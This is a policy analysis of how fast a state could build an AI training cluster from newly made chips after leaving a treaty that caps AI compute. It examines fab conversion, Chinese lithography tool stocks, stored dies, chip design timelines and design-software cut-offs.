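# Breakout from declared chip factories after withdrawal from an AI treaty

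## What does it mean to break out from declared chip factories?

Suppose an AI treaty limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, but lets its members keep making the specialised chips that training needs. One member has a large chip factory, or fab. Inspectors watch the fab and track every AI chip from the production line to a registered data centre. Then the member gives notice that it is leaving the treaty. When the notice period ends, the inspectors leave. The fab keeps running with the same staff, machines and half-finished wafers, but nobody outside the country can tell where the chips go.

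No such treaty is in force. The scenario comes from proposals, including a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs but allow AI chip production wherever inspectors can track the output, so that people keep the benefits of existing AI. Other proposals are similar. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs and two would cap output.

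Chips attract this attention because they are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can place checks on hardware more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

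The MIRI researchers worry that a country could join the treaty, build up an AI chip supply chain and then withdraw. They note that an AI chip usually stays in service for only a few years, while the capacity to make chips could keep producing them for many years. Their draft treaty would require a withdrawing state to give up or disable its chipmaking equipment before it leaves, so a fab that keeps running after withdrawal implies either a weaker treaty or a state that refuses to comply.

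### Breakout and breakout time

A declared chip factory is one that a state has reported to the treaty body and opened to monitoring. A state breaks out when it uses restricted capacity to do what the treaty forbade, in this case after openly withdrawing. The term comes from nuclear arms control. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson 2021) distinguishes a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from a technical sense, in which it reaches weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. For chip factories, the technical sense raises the harder questions, since the legal step may require little more than sending a letter and waiting.

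Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out until the state has a working AI training cluster of a stated size, built from newly made chips. The MIRI draft uses a much later endpoint, the creation of a superintelligence. That is the outcome its drafters fear, but nobody knows how much computing or research it would take, so any estimate would depend on a guess about AI as well as on what the factories can produce. A cluster is easier to measure because its chips can be counted.

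A breakout time means very little without a stated cluster size. Size is usually given in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach their draft's ceiling for a single training run, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At the same efficiency, 1,600 of them would need about a week. About sixty processors as large as the H100's fit on one silicon wafer, so even if three in four failed, little more than a hundred wafers would supply 1,600 processors, provided each one matched an H100. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 would take nearly 7,000 wafers.

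Breakout time starts when a state decides to break out, which may be well before it announces its withdrawal. If a state needs ten months in all and spends four of them preparing quietly before it gives notice, other governments have six months to react. That warning time, rather than the full breakout time, is what matters to the states that remain in the treaty.

A state that still held its old chips could start training on them as soon as the inspectors left, without needing a fab. New production matters if the treaty has removed or locked the old chips, or if the state wants more computing power than it already has. Scher and colleagues guess, without giving a calculation, that if the world dismantled both its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. This suggests how much delay a treaty might give up by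 leaving the chips and factories in place, a loss they accept so that existing AI can stay in use.

### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

A state that wanted forbidden chips could also stay in the treaty and cheat, either by diverting output from a declared fab or by building a hidden one. Most work on AI treaties concerns this kind of cheating. Scher and Thiergart describe verification as a way of gaining confidence that another party is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development in which each country must detect a rival's secret advance in time to respond, and asks how much monitoring would deter such an advance.

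A state that openly withdraws from the treaty has announced what it is doing, so other states no longer need cameras and seals at the fab to detect it. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for finding covert violations do not prevent overt ones; for those they turn to export controls, sanctions and, in the last resort, force. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt to production as the fallback when tracking fails, but a state that has left the treaty may see no reason to obey an order to halt. The other states depend on having time to respond, so speed matters more to the withdrawing state than concealment.

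Arms control experts have sometimes considered open breakout less troubling than covert breakout. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study of how to detect undeclared weapons and bomb material, leaves out open breakout on the grounds that it gives timely warning. That is reasonable for a study of detection, but the argument is less conclusive for chips, because a warning is timely only if the response takes less time than the breakout.

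Past nuclear violations are a better reason to doubt that states would choose the open route. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), a foreign-policy think tank, counted six countries that international inspectors had found in breach of their nuclear commitments, and all six had worked in secret rather than openly diverting declared material. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran, too, would be more likely to build a weapon in undeclared facilities, a route known as "sneak-out", according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

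This preference may not carry over to chips. A uranium enrichment plant can fit inside a mountain, as Iran's did at Fordow. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because a fab capable of it would be too large and complex to build unseen, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, the secret route is mostly closed for chips. A state can build a declared fab openly, with the treaty's permission.

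A state can also combine the two routes. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, described how Iran might make low-enriched uranium in a known plant and then finish enriching it at a small hidden one. The equivalent for chips would be to prepare secretly and then leave the treaty openly. Engineers could complete a forbidden chip design in an ordinary office, and a purchasing department could buy more spare parts than the factory needs, without anyone touching the production line that inspectors watch.

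### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a package containing one or more processor dies with stacks of memory beside them. A die is a single rectangle of circuitry cut from a wafer. The parts of the package usually come from different factories.

Engineers first design the chip, laying out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They follow a process design kit, which is a fab's set of rules and models for one of its manufacturing processes. These rules differ between fabs, so a company cannot print a design made for one fab's process at another fab without reworking it. Chipmakers call each generation of process a node and give it a name such as 7 nm, though the number no longer measures anything on the chip. When the design is finished, the engineers release it for mask making, a step called tape-out.

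A mask shop then produces the mask set, the patterned plates the fab uses to print each layer of the chip. Each set works for only one design, so a fab making phone processors would need a different set to make AI accelerators, even if its machines could print both.

Inside the fab, machines build circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography tool projects the mask's pattern onto it, and other tools etch the pattern and add new material. The full process takes many hundreds of steps, and the time a wafer takes to go through it is called the cycle time.

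The finest layers of a chip are the hardest to print. EUV lithography prints them with extreme-ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, but only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV tools, and export controls keep them out of China. A fab without EUV can use immersion DUV, which sends 193 nm deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. To print small features this way, the fab has to expose a single layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning. The extra exposures take time and can introduce defects, which lower the yield, or share of dies that work.

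The processor's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from elsewhere. HBM is a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Koopmanschap and Barten list only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Without HBM, a state with an excellent logic fab could not turn its processors into competitive accelerators.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with wiring far finer than a circuit board can carry. Production is also concentrated at this step, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, at comparable scale or yield. Technicians test the dies before packaging and the whole accelerator afterwards, because one bad memory stack can spoil a package with a good processor.

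Accelerators that pass testing go into servers, along with ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling equipment, and the servers go into a data centre with enough electricity to run them together. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take 12 months. A state that planned ahead could put up the building while the wafers were still in the fab, or clear out an existing data centre.

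### What sets the pace

Because some of these steps can run side by side, adding up their durations would overstate the breakout time. If a data centre is waiting and output is steady, a rough expression is

T = t₁ + N / r

where t₁ is the time from the decision to the first finished accelerators, N is the size of the cluster in H100-equivalents, and r is the number of H100-equivalents that the state turns out each month. Every accelerator needs a processor, memory and a slot on the packaging line, so the scarcest of them fixes r. To take invented numbers, a state that needed six months to reach its first accelerators and then made 10,000 H100-equivalents a month would have its cluster of 100,000 after 16 months. Doubling the output would save five months. Finishing the chip design beforehand could only cut into the first six.

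A breakout depends heavily on the fabs, lithography tools, packaging lines, and stored memory and materials already in the country when it leaves the treaty, because imports may stop once other governments react. A ready design matters most at the start, since a fab can't make accelerators without a taped-out chip design and a mask set. After that, cycle time, yield, and the supply of HBM and packaging determine when the first accelerators appear and how quickly the rest follow.

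The tools also have to keep running throughout that time. Lithography machines and other tools on the production line need calibration, software and spare parts, much of which comes from the companies that made them. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in the controls on servicing after a sale have let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. A state that withdrew from an AI treaty would have to expect foreign governments to try to close such gaps.

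## What would the withdrawing state already have?

With imports likely to stop, a withdrawing state's pace depends above all on what its fabs were making before the inspectors left.

### Three kinds of conversion

A fab that already makes AI chips would need no physical changes after withdrawal. The treaty allowed it to make them as long as inspectors could track the output, so it already has the masks and process recipes. Wafers that were partway through production at withdrawal would still become the same chips, and the state would only change where they go. If the treaty had allowed only chips with a built-in limit on training, the fab might need new masks to make chips without the limit.

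A fab that makes phone or server processors on the same node has more to do. Its tools can print fine enough features and its engineers know how to keep the process stable, but the fab still needs an AI chip design fitted to its process and a new set of masks. The engineers then run test wafers, find out which dies fail and why, and adjust the process until the yield is acceptable. The industry calls this work requalification.

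The adjustment is harder because AI dies are much bigger than phone dies. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a bigger die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. With an invented figure of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of 1 cm² would yield 82 percent. The Ascend 910C, the best AI chip that the Chinese company Huawei had in 2025, contains two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, and only 26 percent of those would work on the same line. Huawei cut the dies to about 4 cm² for its successor, the Ascend 950, which would raise the figure to 45 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, because Huawei now relies less on TSMC and more on a Chinese fab.

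That fab belongs to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which makes phone processors and AI chips with the same 7 nm-class processes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that SMIC gave AI chips only a small share of this capacity because small phone dies were better business, but judged that the split could change quickly. SMIC already moves capacity between products as orders shift. Its co-chief executive explained that it did so in the third quarter of 2026, when Chinese demand grew faster than demand elsewhere (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Much of that growth, however, was in power, memory and controller chips.

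Converting a fab on an older node, such as one that makes 28 nm chips for cars, is a much larger job. The narrowest line that a lithography tool can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the width of the line, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens collects. The coefficient k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. An immersion DUV tool uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has an NA of 1.35, so it can print lines no narrower than about 36 nm. Each line needs a gap of about its own width beside it, so the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, must be at least 72 nm.

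Advanced chips need a much finer pitch. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the pitch of the finest metal lines as 64 nm in TSMC's 16 nm process, 40 nm in its 7 nm process and 28 nm in its 5 nm process. TSMC and SMIC both reached 7 nm without EUV by using a kind of multiple patterning that turns each printed line into four. Machines coat the sides of the line with a thin film, etch the original line away, and then repeat both steps on the film that remains.

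An older fab may own the right scanners (the industry's name for these lithography tools) and still be unable to do this. It would also need more etching and deposition machines for the extra steps, better measuring equipment to keep the layers aligned, and, most importantly, a working process of many hundreds of steps that engineers have tuned to one another.

No one has timed these conversions in a breakout, so any durations are estimates. If the design is ready, a phone-chip line might start a few months behind a line that was already making AI chips. An older line would probably start a year or more behind even with help from an experienced fab, and several years behind without it. SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips in 2022, and three years later Patel and colleagues still described its yields on that class of process as poor, although SMIC had imported tools throughout. Copying a process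 that already works should be faster than inventing it. But Chinese plans to expand advanced output about fivefold had a horizon of one to two years even with imports still arriving, according to Nikkei's sources, as relayed in Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

To estimate how quickly a country could break out, inspectors should therefore focus more on how many 7 nm lines it has than on whether those lines make phone chips or AI chips.

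### China's lithography tools

China is the most useful case because it has a large chip industry, cannot buy EUV tools and has been studied unusually closely. The fullest public count of its immersion scanners comes from Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls. In a September 2026 study, they estimated that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*). About 270 are NXT:1980i-type scanners, which are good enough to make 7 nm-class chips. Another 28 are newer and about 45 are older.

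Most of the growth is recent. Brown and Khan's figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, include about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, at a cost of more than $13 billion. If the figures are right, Chinese buyers took more than two thirds of the immersion tools ASML sold worldwide in those years (129 and 131). Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody can reconstruct the Chinese purchases from ASML's published accounts, though the large share of ASML's revenue that came from China in both years makes the figures plausible.

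More than 300 of these machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That figure may be too high. Brown and Khan counted imports and did not subtract scanners that their owners had retired or re-exported, and it is unclear how many of the rest still work. Some belong to memory makers, which need them for their own products.

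The Dutch government has required export licences for the newer models since September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i since September 2024, but it still approves individual sales of the NXT:1980i. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese firms as aggressively buying tools that the rules deny only to particular companies.

Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with all the other equipment it needs, could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a year. As a rough check, *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) gives a scanner of this class a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million wafer passes a year. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. Assuming 100 passes per wafer, one scanner could process 24,000 wafers a year. About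 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, and each 910C uses two. If only one die in five worked, each wafer would supply eight accelerators, and the scanner would support 192,000 a year. Maintenance downtime would bring the result closer to Brown and Khan's figure, but printing the coarser layers on cheaper tools would raise the total.

At Brown and Khan's rate, 270 scanners could support 27 million accelerators a year, more than thirty times the 805,000 Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. China's output is far below this because most of the scanners are in the wrong fabs and China lacks the other equipment, memory and packaging lines it would need. The number of scanners helps estimate what China might convert over several years but is a poor guide to its output in the first few months.

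Analysts disagree about how easily China could bring the remaining scanners into use. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, China can expand 7 nm production only through imports until it has good enough immersion tools of its own. Brown and Khan describe three ways around this limit. A company could upgrade an older line, move whole scanners or key parts to an advanced fab, or send half-finished wafers back and forth between fabs so that each performs part of the process. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC could reach well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm just by regrouping the DUV tools it already had.

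That estimate assumes that the rest of the factory can follow the scanners, and it doesn't cover how long the move would take. Sharing wafers looks like the quickest of the three routes, since no heavy machine has to move. SMIC may already be able to do this. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that an automated overhead track connects two SMIC fabs, one under American sanctions and the other officially for older chips, and can carry wafers between them. Inspectors who treated such buildings as separate declared fabs would misjudge what the buildings could do together.

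### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that its capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output of advanced wafers below 20,000 in February 2026, presumably also per month. Part of the gap may come from the difference between capacity and finished output, or from different definitions of "advanced".

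The lower figure, 20,000 wafers a month, may be enough for a breakout to a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the same pessimistic yield of one die in five, those wafers would provide enough processors for about 160,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. The cluster would need more than 100,000 910Cs because each is weaker than an H100, but a month or two of wafers should still cover it. This assumes that SMIC makes nothing else on those lines and that memory and packaging keep up. At present they would not, because Chinese producers make too little HBM.

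SMIC has little idle capacity for a sudden order. It used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes Chinese AI chip designers competing for SMIC's advanced capacity. A breakout would have to displace other customers. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that this would do China little harm, since phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi bought their processors from TSMC. TSMC might well stop supplying them after a treaty withdrawal, but a government that had decided to break out could probably tolerate a shortage of new phones.

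Whether SMIC has reached 5 nm depends on the measure used. SMIC calls its processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of using node numbers. A microscope study of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on N+3, found a metal pitch of 32.5 nm, according to the Czech technology site Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*. That is much closer to TSMC's 5 nm process than to its 7 nm process. But the estimated transistor density, about 113 million per square millimetre, is only slightly above that of TSMC's 6 nm process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, puts N+3 in the 7 nm class and finds it still well behind foreign processes in efficiency.

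The optics would let SMIC make even finer features. SemiAnalysis calculated that an immersion tool using quadruple patterning could make the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process at a k₁ of 0.39, well above the physical limit of 0.25. But Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that its yield may be as low as 20 percent.

A commercial foundry would find an immature, low-yield 5 nm process hard to justify. A state racing to finish a cluster might accept the expense, but low yield also uses up machine time, which the state could not easily replace. It might finish sooner with the older N+2 process if more dies survived, even though each chip would do less. For a first cluster, the 5 nm process would add little to what the state could already make with N+2 and N+3.

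### Chinese-made lithography tools

In July 2026 several outlets reported that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV tools. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group and referred to mass production, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for the same year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives about five machines for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, which are small quantities for mass production.

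By Brown and Khan's count, China has imported 298 scanners of the NXT:1980i type or newer. Even if Aishengna met both targets, its 25 machines would add less than a tenth to that total. ASML shipped more than five times as many machines in 2025 as Aishengna's 25.

Also, some of the 25 might not be useful by then. The figures come from anonymous sources. In CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, William Beavington, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, pointed out that earlier reports of Chinese success with immersion tools had proved false. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, added that delivering such a machine is easier than keeping it running around the clock for a year.

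For a breakout in the next year or two, these tools matter mainly as a possible source of replacements and experience. They would matter much more to a state that joined a treaty now and left in the 2030s. By then a domestic toolmaker might supply whole fabs, and foreign vendors would have lost much of their leverage over the state.

China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. A team led by former ASML engineers had built a prototype by December 2025, and TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed reports that the team had reverse-engineered older ASML tools. Tom's Hardware noted in August 2026 that the prototype had made no chips. Even with a light source and mirrors that work together in a laboratory, much work remains before a machine can print thousands of wafers a week with nearly perfect alignment.

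A smuggled EUV tool would be a shortcut. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked ASML whether one had reached China. ASML denied shipping any EUV machine there, according to the business site Verdict, and the Commerce Department did not comment on whether it had evidence. ASML is an interested party, but the claim that a tool reached China is hard to believe anyway, because each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and a fab would struggle to install and run one without ASML's help. A single tool would be more useful to engineers trying to copy it than to a production line.

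### Other states

Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would begin with much better processes than SMIC's. The AI Futures Project notes that TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm. Because TSMC's Taiwanese fabs have EUV tools and already produce the processors for most of the world's leading AI accelerators, many of their lines would need no conversion. Each wafer would also yield far more computing power than an SMIC wafer. Taiwan is weaker in memory, where its chipmakers depend largely on foreign companies.

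South Korea has the most balanced position of the three. Samsung makes advanced logic with EUV, and Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three suppliers of HBM. South Korea's logic lines are much smaller than Taiwan's. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis judged that SMIC could regroup its existing DUV tools to reach more 7 nm capacity than Samsung's and Intel's foundry lines combined had at 7 nm and below.

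The United States has Intel's fabs, the memory maker Micron, and companies that lead the world in etching, deposition and measuring tools. But TSMC owns some of the most advanced fabs in the country, and a withdrawing government could not assume that TSMC would cooperate. All three states also depend on ASML for their scanners.

A state with only mature fabs would face the slow kind of conversion at all of them. Its older scanners would not rule out advanced chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that even dry DUV tools, which lack the film of water, could reach the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7 nm process with quadruple patterning. But a state that has never run an advanced process would have to develop one on poor tools, without foreign help, while other governments watched. Several years seems an optimistic estimate for that development.

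A withdrawing state may still be at an early stage of building chip factories, as India is. Tata Electronics is planning a large fab in Gujarat, and ASML agreed in May 2026 to supply lithography equipment and help start up and expand the plant. If ASML left halfway through this work, India would have an unfinished factory.

### Tools in warehouses and dies in storage

A withdrawing state may also own chipmaking tools that a count of working fabs would miss. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Chinese buyers could have a tool delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab. They wrote in 2025 that buyers stockpile to get ahead of export controls. Governments usually announce these controls in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands often follow the United States only after six months or more, if at all, so buyers have time to order years' worth of equipment before a restriction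 takes effect.

Huawei has been building its own network of fabs in the same period. Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, enough to make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Since SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic in August 2026, much of that equipment has evidently not yet added advanced capacity.

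An uninstalled scanner cannot print anything until a fab has clean space, power and cooling for it. Technicians then have to assemble and calibrate it, and process engineers have to match it to the fab's other scanners. Matching is demanding at 7 nm because successive layers may go through different machines and have to line up within about 2.5 nm. The makers' engineers normally do much of this installation and would probably be unavailable after a withdrawal. Stored scanners therefore help most in a breakout that lasts a year or more, unless the state strips them for parts to keep its working scanners running.

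Any stored processor dies would help the withdrawing state immediately, because they are already designed, printed and tested and need only memory, packaging and final testing. Huawei acquired such a stock from TSMC, partly by ordering through other companies, including the chip designer Sophgo. Patel and colleagues counted more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, obtained in breach of American export controls. At two dies per accelerator, that was enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs.

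A die bank changes the earlier expression for breakout time. If S is the number of H100-equivalents that the state can assemble from stored dies while it waits for new ones, then

T = t₁ + (N − S) / r

The earlier example used invented figures of six months to the first new accelerators and 10,000 H100-equivalents a month after that, so a cluster of 100,000 took 16 months. A bank holding enough for 30,000 would cut this to 13 months. With enough banked for all 100,000, the state wouldn't need the fab for its first cluster, and the breakout would take only as long as packaging and assembly.

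Huawei has probably used up most of its TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by about the middle of 2026, and Fedasiuk and Torres wrote in April 2026 that the stock was running down. But China may be building up a new stock of Ascend dies. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to make more of these dies than it had high-bandwidth memory for. If that is still true, the surplus dies are piling up until more memory arrives.

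A treaty that tracked only complete accelerators would miss unpackaged dies, which would be much easier to hide than a fab. The dies for 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, laid flat, would cover about half a tennis court.

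## Does the state need a chip design ready before it leaves?

Once its stored dies run out, a withdrawing state depends on its fab, and the fab needs a chip design. A state that already produces AI accelerators has one, but a state that began designing only after leaving the treaty would probably need one to three years before its fab could start its first AI wafer, however many lithography tools it owned.

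### From an idea to a working chip

Architects first decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit beside them and how fast the links to other chips must run. They test these choices in software models, because arithmetic units waste silicon when they sit idle waiting for data.

Logic designers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what each part of the chip does in each clock cycle. Most of this code does not depend on a particular fab.

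Verification engineers look for mistakes in the code while others are still writing it. They simulate the chip, prove some of its properties mathematically and run it on emulators, large machines that imitate a chip before it exists. An emulator working at 1 MHz needs 25 minutes to reproduce one second of a 1.5 GHz chip's operation. Engineers can therefore test only a small fraction of what the chip will later do, and they miss some mistakes.

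In physical design, EDA software converts the RTL code into logic gates, places each gate and routes the wires between them. Engineers repeat these steps until every signal arrives on time, every part gets enough power and the layout meets the fab's rules, and then they tape out the design.

The shapes still need altering before the mask shop can use them. Light bends as it passes through a mask, so a fine pattern would print with rounded corners and thinned lines. Optical proximity correction software compensates by distorting the pattern in advance, as Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* explains. The right distortion depends on the fab's scanners and process.

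The first wafers from the fab, known as first silicon, show whether the chip works. Engineers can sometimes work around a fault with software. If the fault is in the wiring, they may need new masks only for the upper layers, and they can use those masks to finish wafers held back before the wiring stage. A fault in the transistors usually requires a mostly new mask set and another full run through the fab.

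### How long a design takes

A high-performance chip on a leading process usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI says that Jalapeño, an accelerator it developed with the chip company Broadcom for running language models, took nine months from initial design to tape-out. OpenAI believes that no comparable chip has reached tape-out faster.

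That figure depends on the start date used. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of SemiAnalysis, say design work began in mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Tom's Hardware reported that by October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom had already worked together for more than 18 months. They planned to deploy the chip from late 2026, about two and a half years after the first hires. The project also had Broadcom's experienced engineers and, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TSMC's 3 nm process.

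A withdrawing state with an experienced team and a clear idea of the chip it wanted might finish the design in little more than nine months. A state that had to assemble the team first should expect to take closer to the usual two or three years.

Companies rarely publish how long it takes to correct a chip design, so these are estimates. A change to the wiring alone might take two or three months, including time to find the fault, make the masks and finish the partly processed wafers. A correction that affects the transistors might take four to six months, because the new wafers have to start from bare silicon.

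Costs are also uncertain. A reasonable guess for a new 7 nm accelerator is a few hundred million dollars, mostly for engineers, software and masks. Correcting a design might cost tens of millions at most, and moving one to another fab might cost around a hundred million. These costs would not stop a government whose chipmakers have spent far more on lithography tools. It would have more trouble finding experienced designers quickly than finding the money.

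### Why a TSMC design won't print at SMIC

If a state has the complete files for an accelerator that TSMC makes at 7 nm, but its own fab runs SMIC's 7 nm-class process, it would have to rework the files before its mask shop could use them.

Engineers laid out the chip with TSMC's process design kit. The kit's rules cover the width and spacing of every line and which neighbouring lines need separate exposures. Its models describe TSMC's transistors and wires, and it usually comes with libraries of ready-made gates and memory cells drawn to fit the rules. SMIC's rules differ, so parts of the layout would violate them, and some lines would merge or break when printed.

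Even if another fab prints the shapes correctly, signals may arrive at the wrong time. At 1.5 GHz, a signal has 667 picoseconds to get through its gates and wires before the next clock tick. A hypothetical path that takes 640 picoseconds at TSMC would take 704 at a fab whose transistors and wires made it 10 percent slower, so the signal would arrive late. The state could fix this by lowering the clock to 1.42 GHz and accepting a slower chip. But some signals would arrive too early relative to the clock, and engineers would have to change the circuit to fix those, because slowing the clock doesn't help.

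A team moving a chip design to another manufacturing process can reuse the architecture, the RTL code, the software and most of the verification tests, but must redo the layout, the memory arrays and the input/output circuits. A move between two processes of the same generation would probably take an experienced team six to eighteen months, though that range is an estimate. The move also renews the risk of faults in the first chips produced.

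Huawei's Ascend line is the obvious example, although the record is unclear. The original Ascend 910 of 2019 relied on foreign fabs (Grunewald and Phenicie 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). Patel and colleagues count later Ascend dies from both TSMC and SMIC, which would mean that Huawei has a working layout for each. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations), McGuire suspects that TSMC may have made most or even all of the Ascend 910B and 910C dies, and SMIC few or none, because Huawei's own plans give the Ascend 950 less processing power than the 910C.

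McGuire's evidence that SMIC struggles to make large dies is stronger than his evidence that it has made none. Poor yield is the likely reason for the 950's smaller dies, and it would explain the drop whether SMIC had made some large dies or none. His doubt still matters for estimating breakout time, because Huawei may sell chips that SMIC cannot make. Inspectors would want to know which accelerator designs the declared fab has already made.

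### The licensed blocks inside a chip

Most chip designers license some reusable blocks of circuitry, called IP cores, from specialist suppliers. In an accelerator, the most important licensed blocks are often the memory interface, which exchanges data with the HBM, and the high-speed links that join thousands of accelerators into one cluster.

These blocks are difficult to design because they are partly analogue. An ordinary gate only has to distinguish a one from a zero, but a fast link has to recover billions of bits a second from a weak, distorted voltage. Its behaviour depends on small details of the transistors, so a supplier designs and tests the block separately for each process. A state without a working memory interface could make perfect arithmetic units but would have no way to supply them with data from memory.

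If suppliers withdrew, the state would keep the blocks it already had, and suppliers could not remove them from finished layouts. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025) relays a Chinese report that customers could keep using blocks they had downloaded but could not download new ones. A supplier might sue over a revoked licence, but that would be unlikely to deter a government that had just left a treaty.

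The loss would affect later chips. The state would need new interfaces for a new generation of HBM or a new process, and it would have to find faults in the old interfaces without the people who designed them. An established design that already has all its blocks is therefore much better protected than an ambitious new one.

### The 2025 cut-off of design software

Three companies dominate EDA: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, put their combined share of the Chinese market above 70 percent in 2025, and EE Times China puts it above 80 percent.

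Customers typically run the software on their own computers but rent the right to use it. Synopsys contracts usually last between two and three and a half years, according to TrendForce, and the company issues a new licence key each year. It also supplies corrections and new versions, and its engineers help customers with difficult designs.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department abruptly required all three companies to get an export licence before supplying their tools to anyone in China. Export Compliance Daily (2025) dates Cadence's letter from the department to 23 May, and Synopsys (2025) received its own on 29 May. According to an internal letter described in the Taipei Times (2025), Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and refuse new orders, and it closed its support website to Chinese customers.

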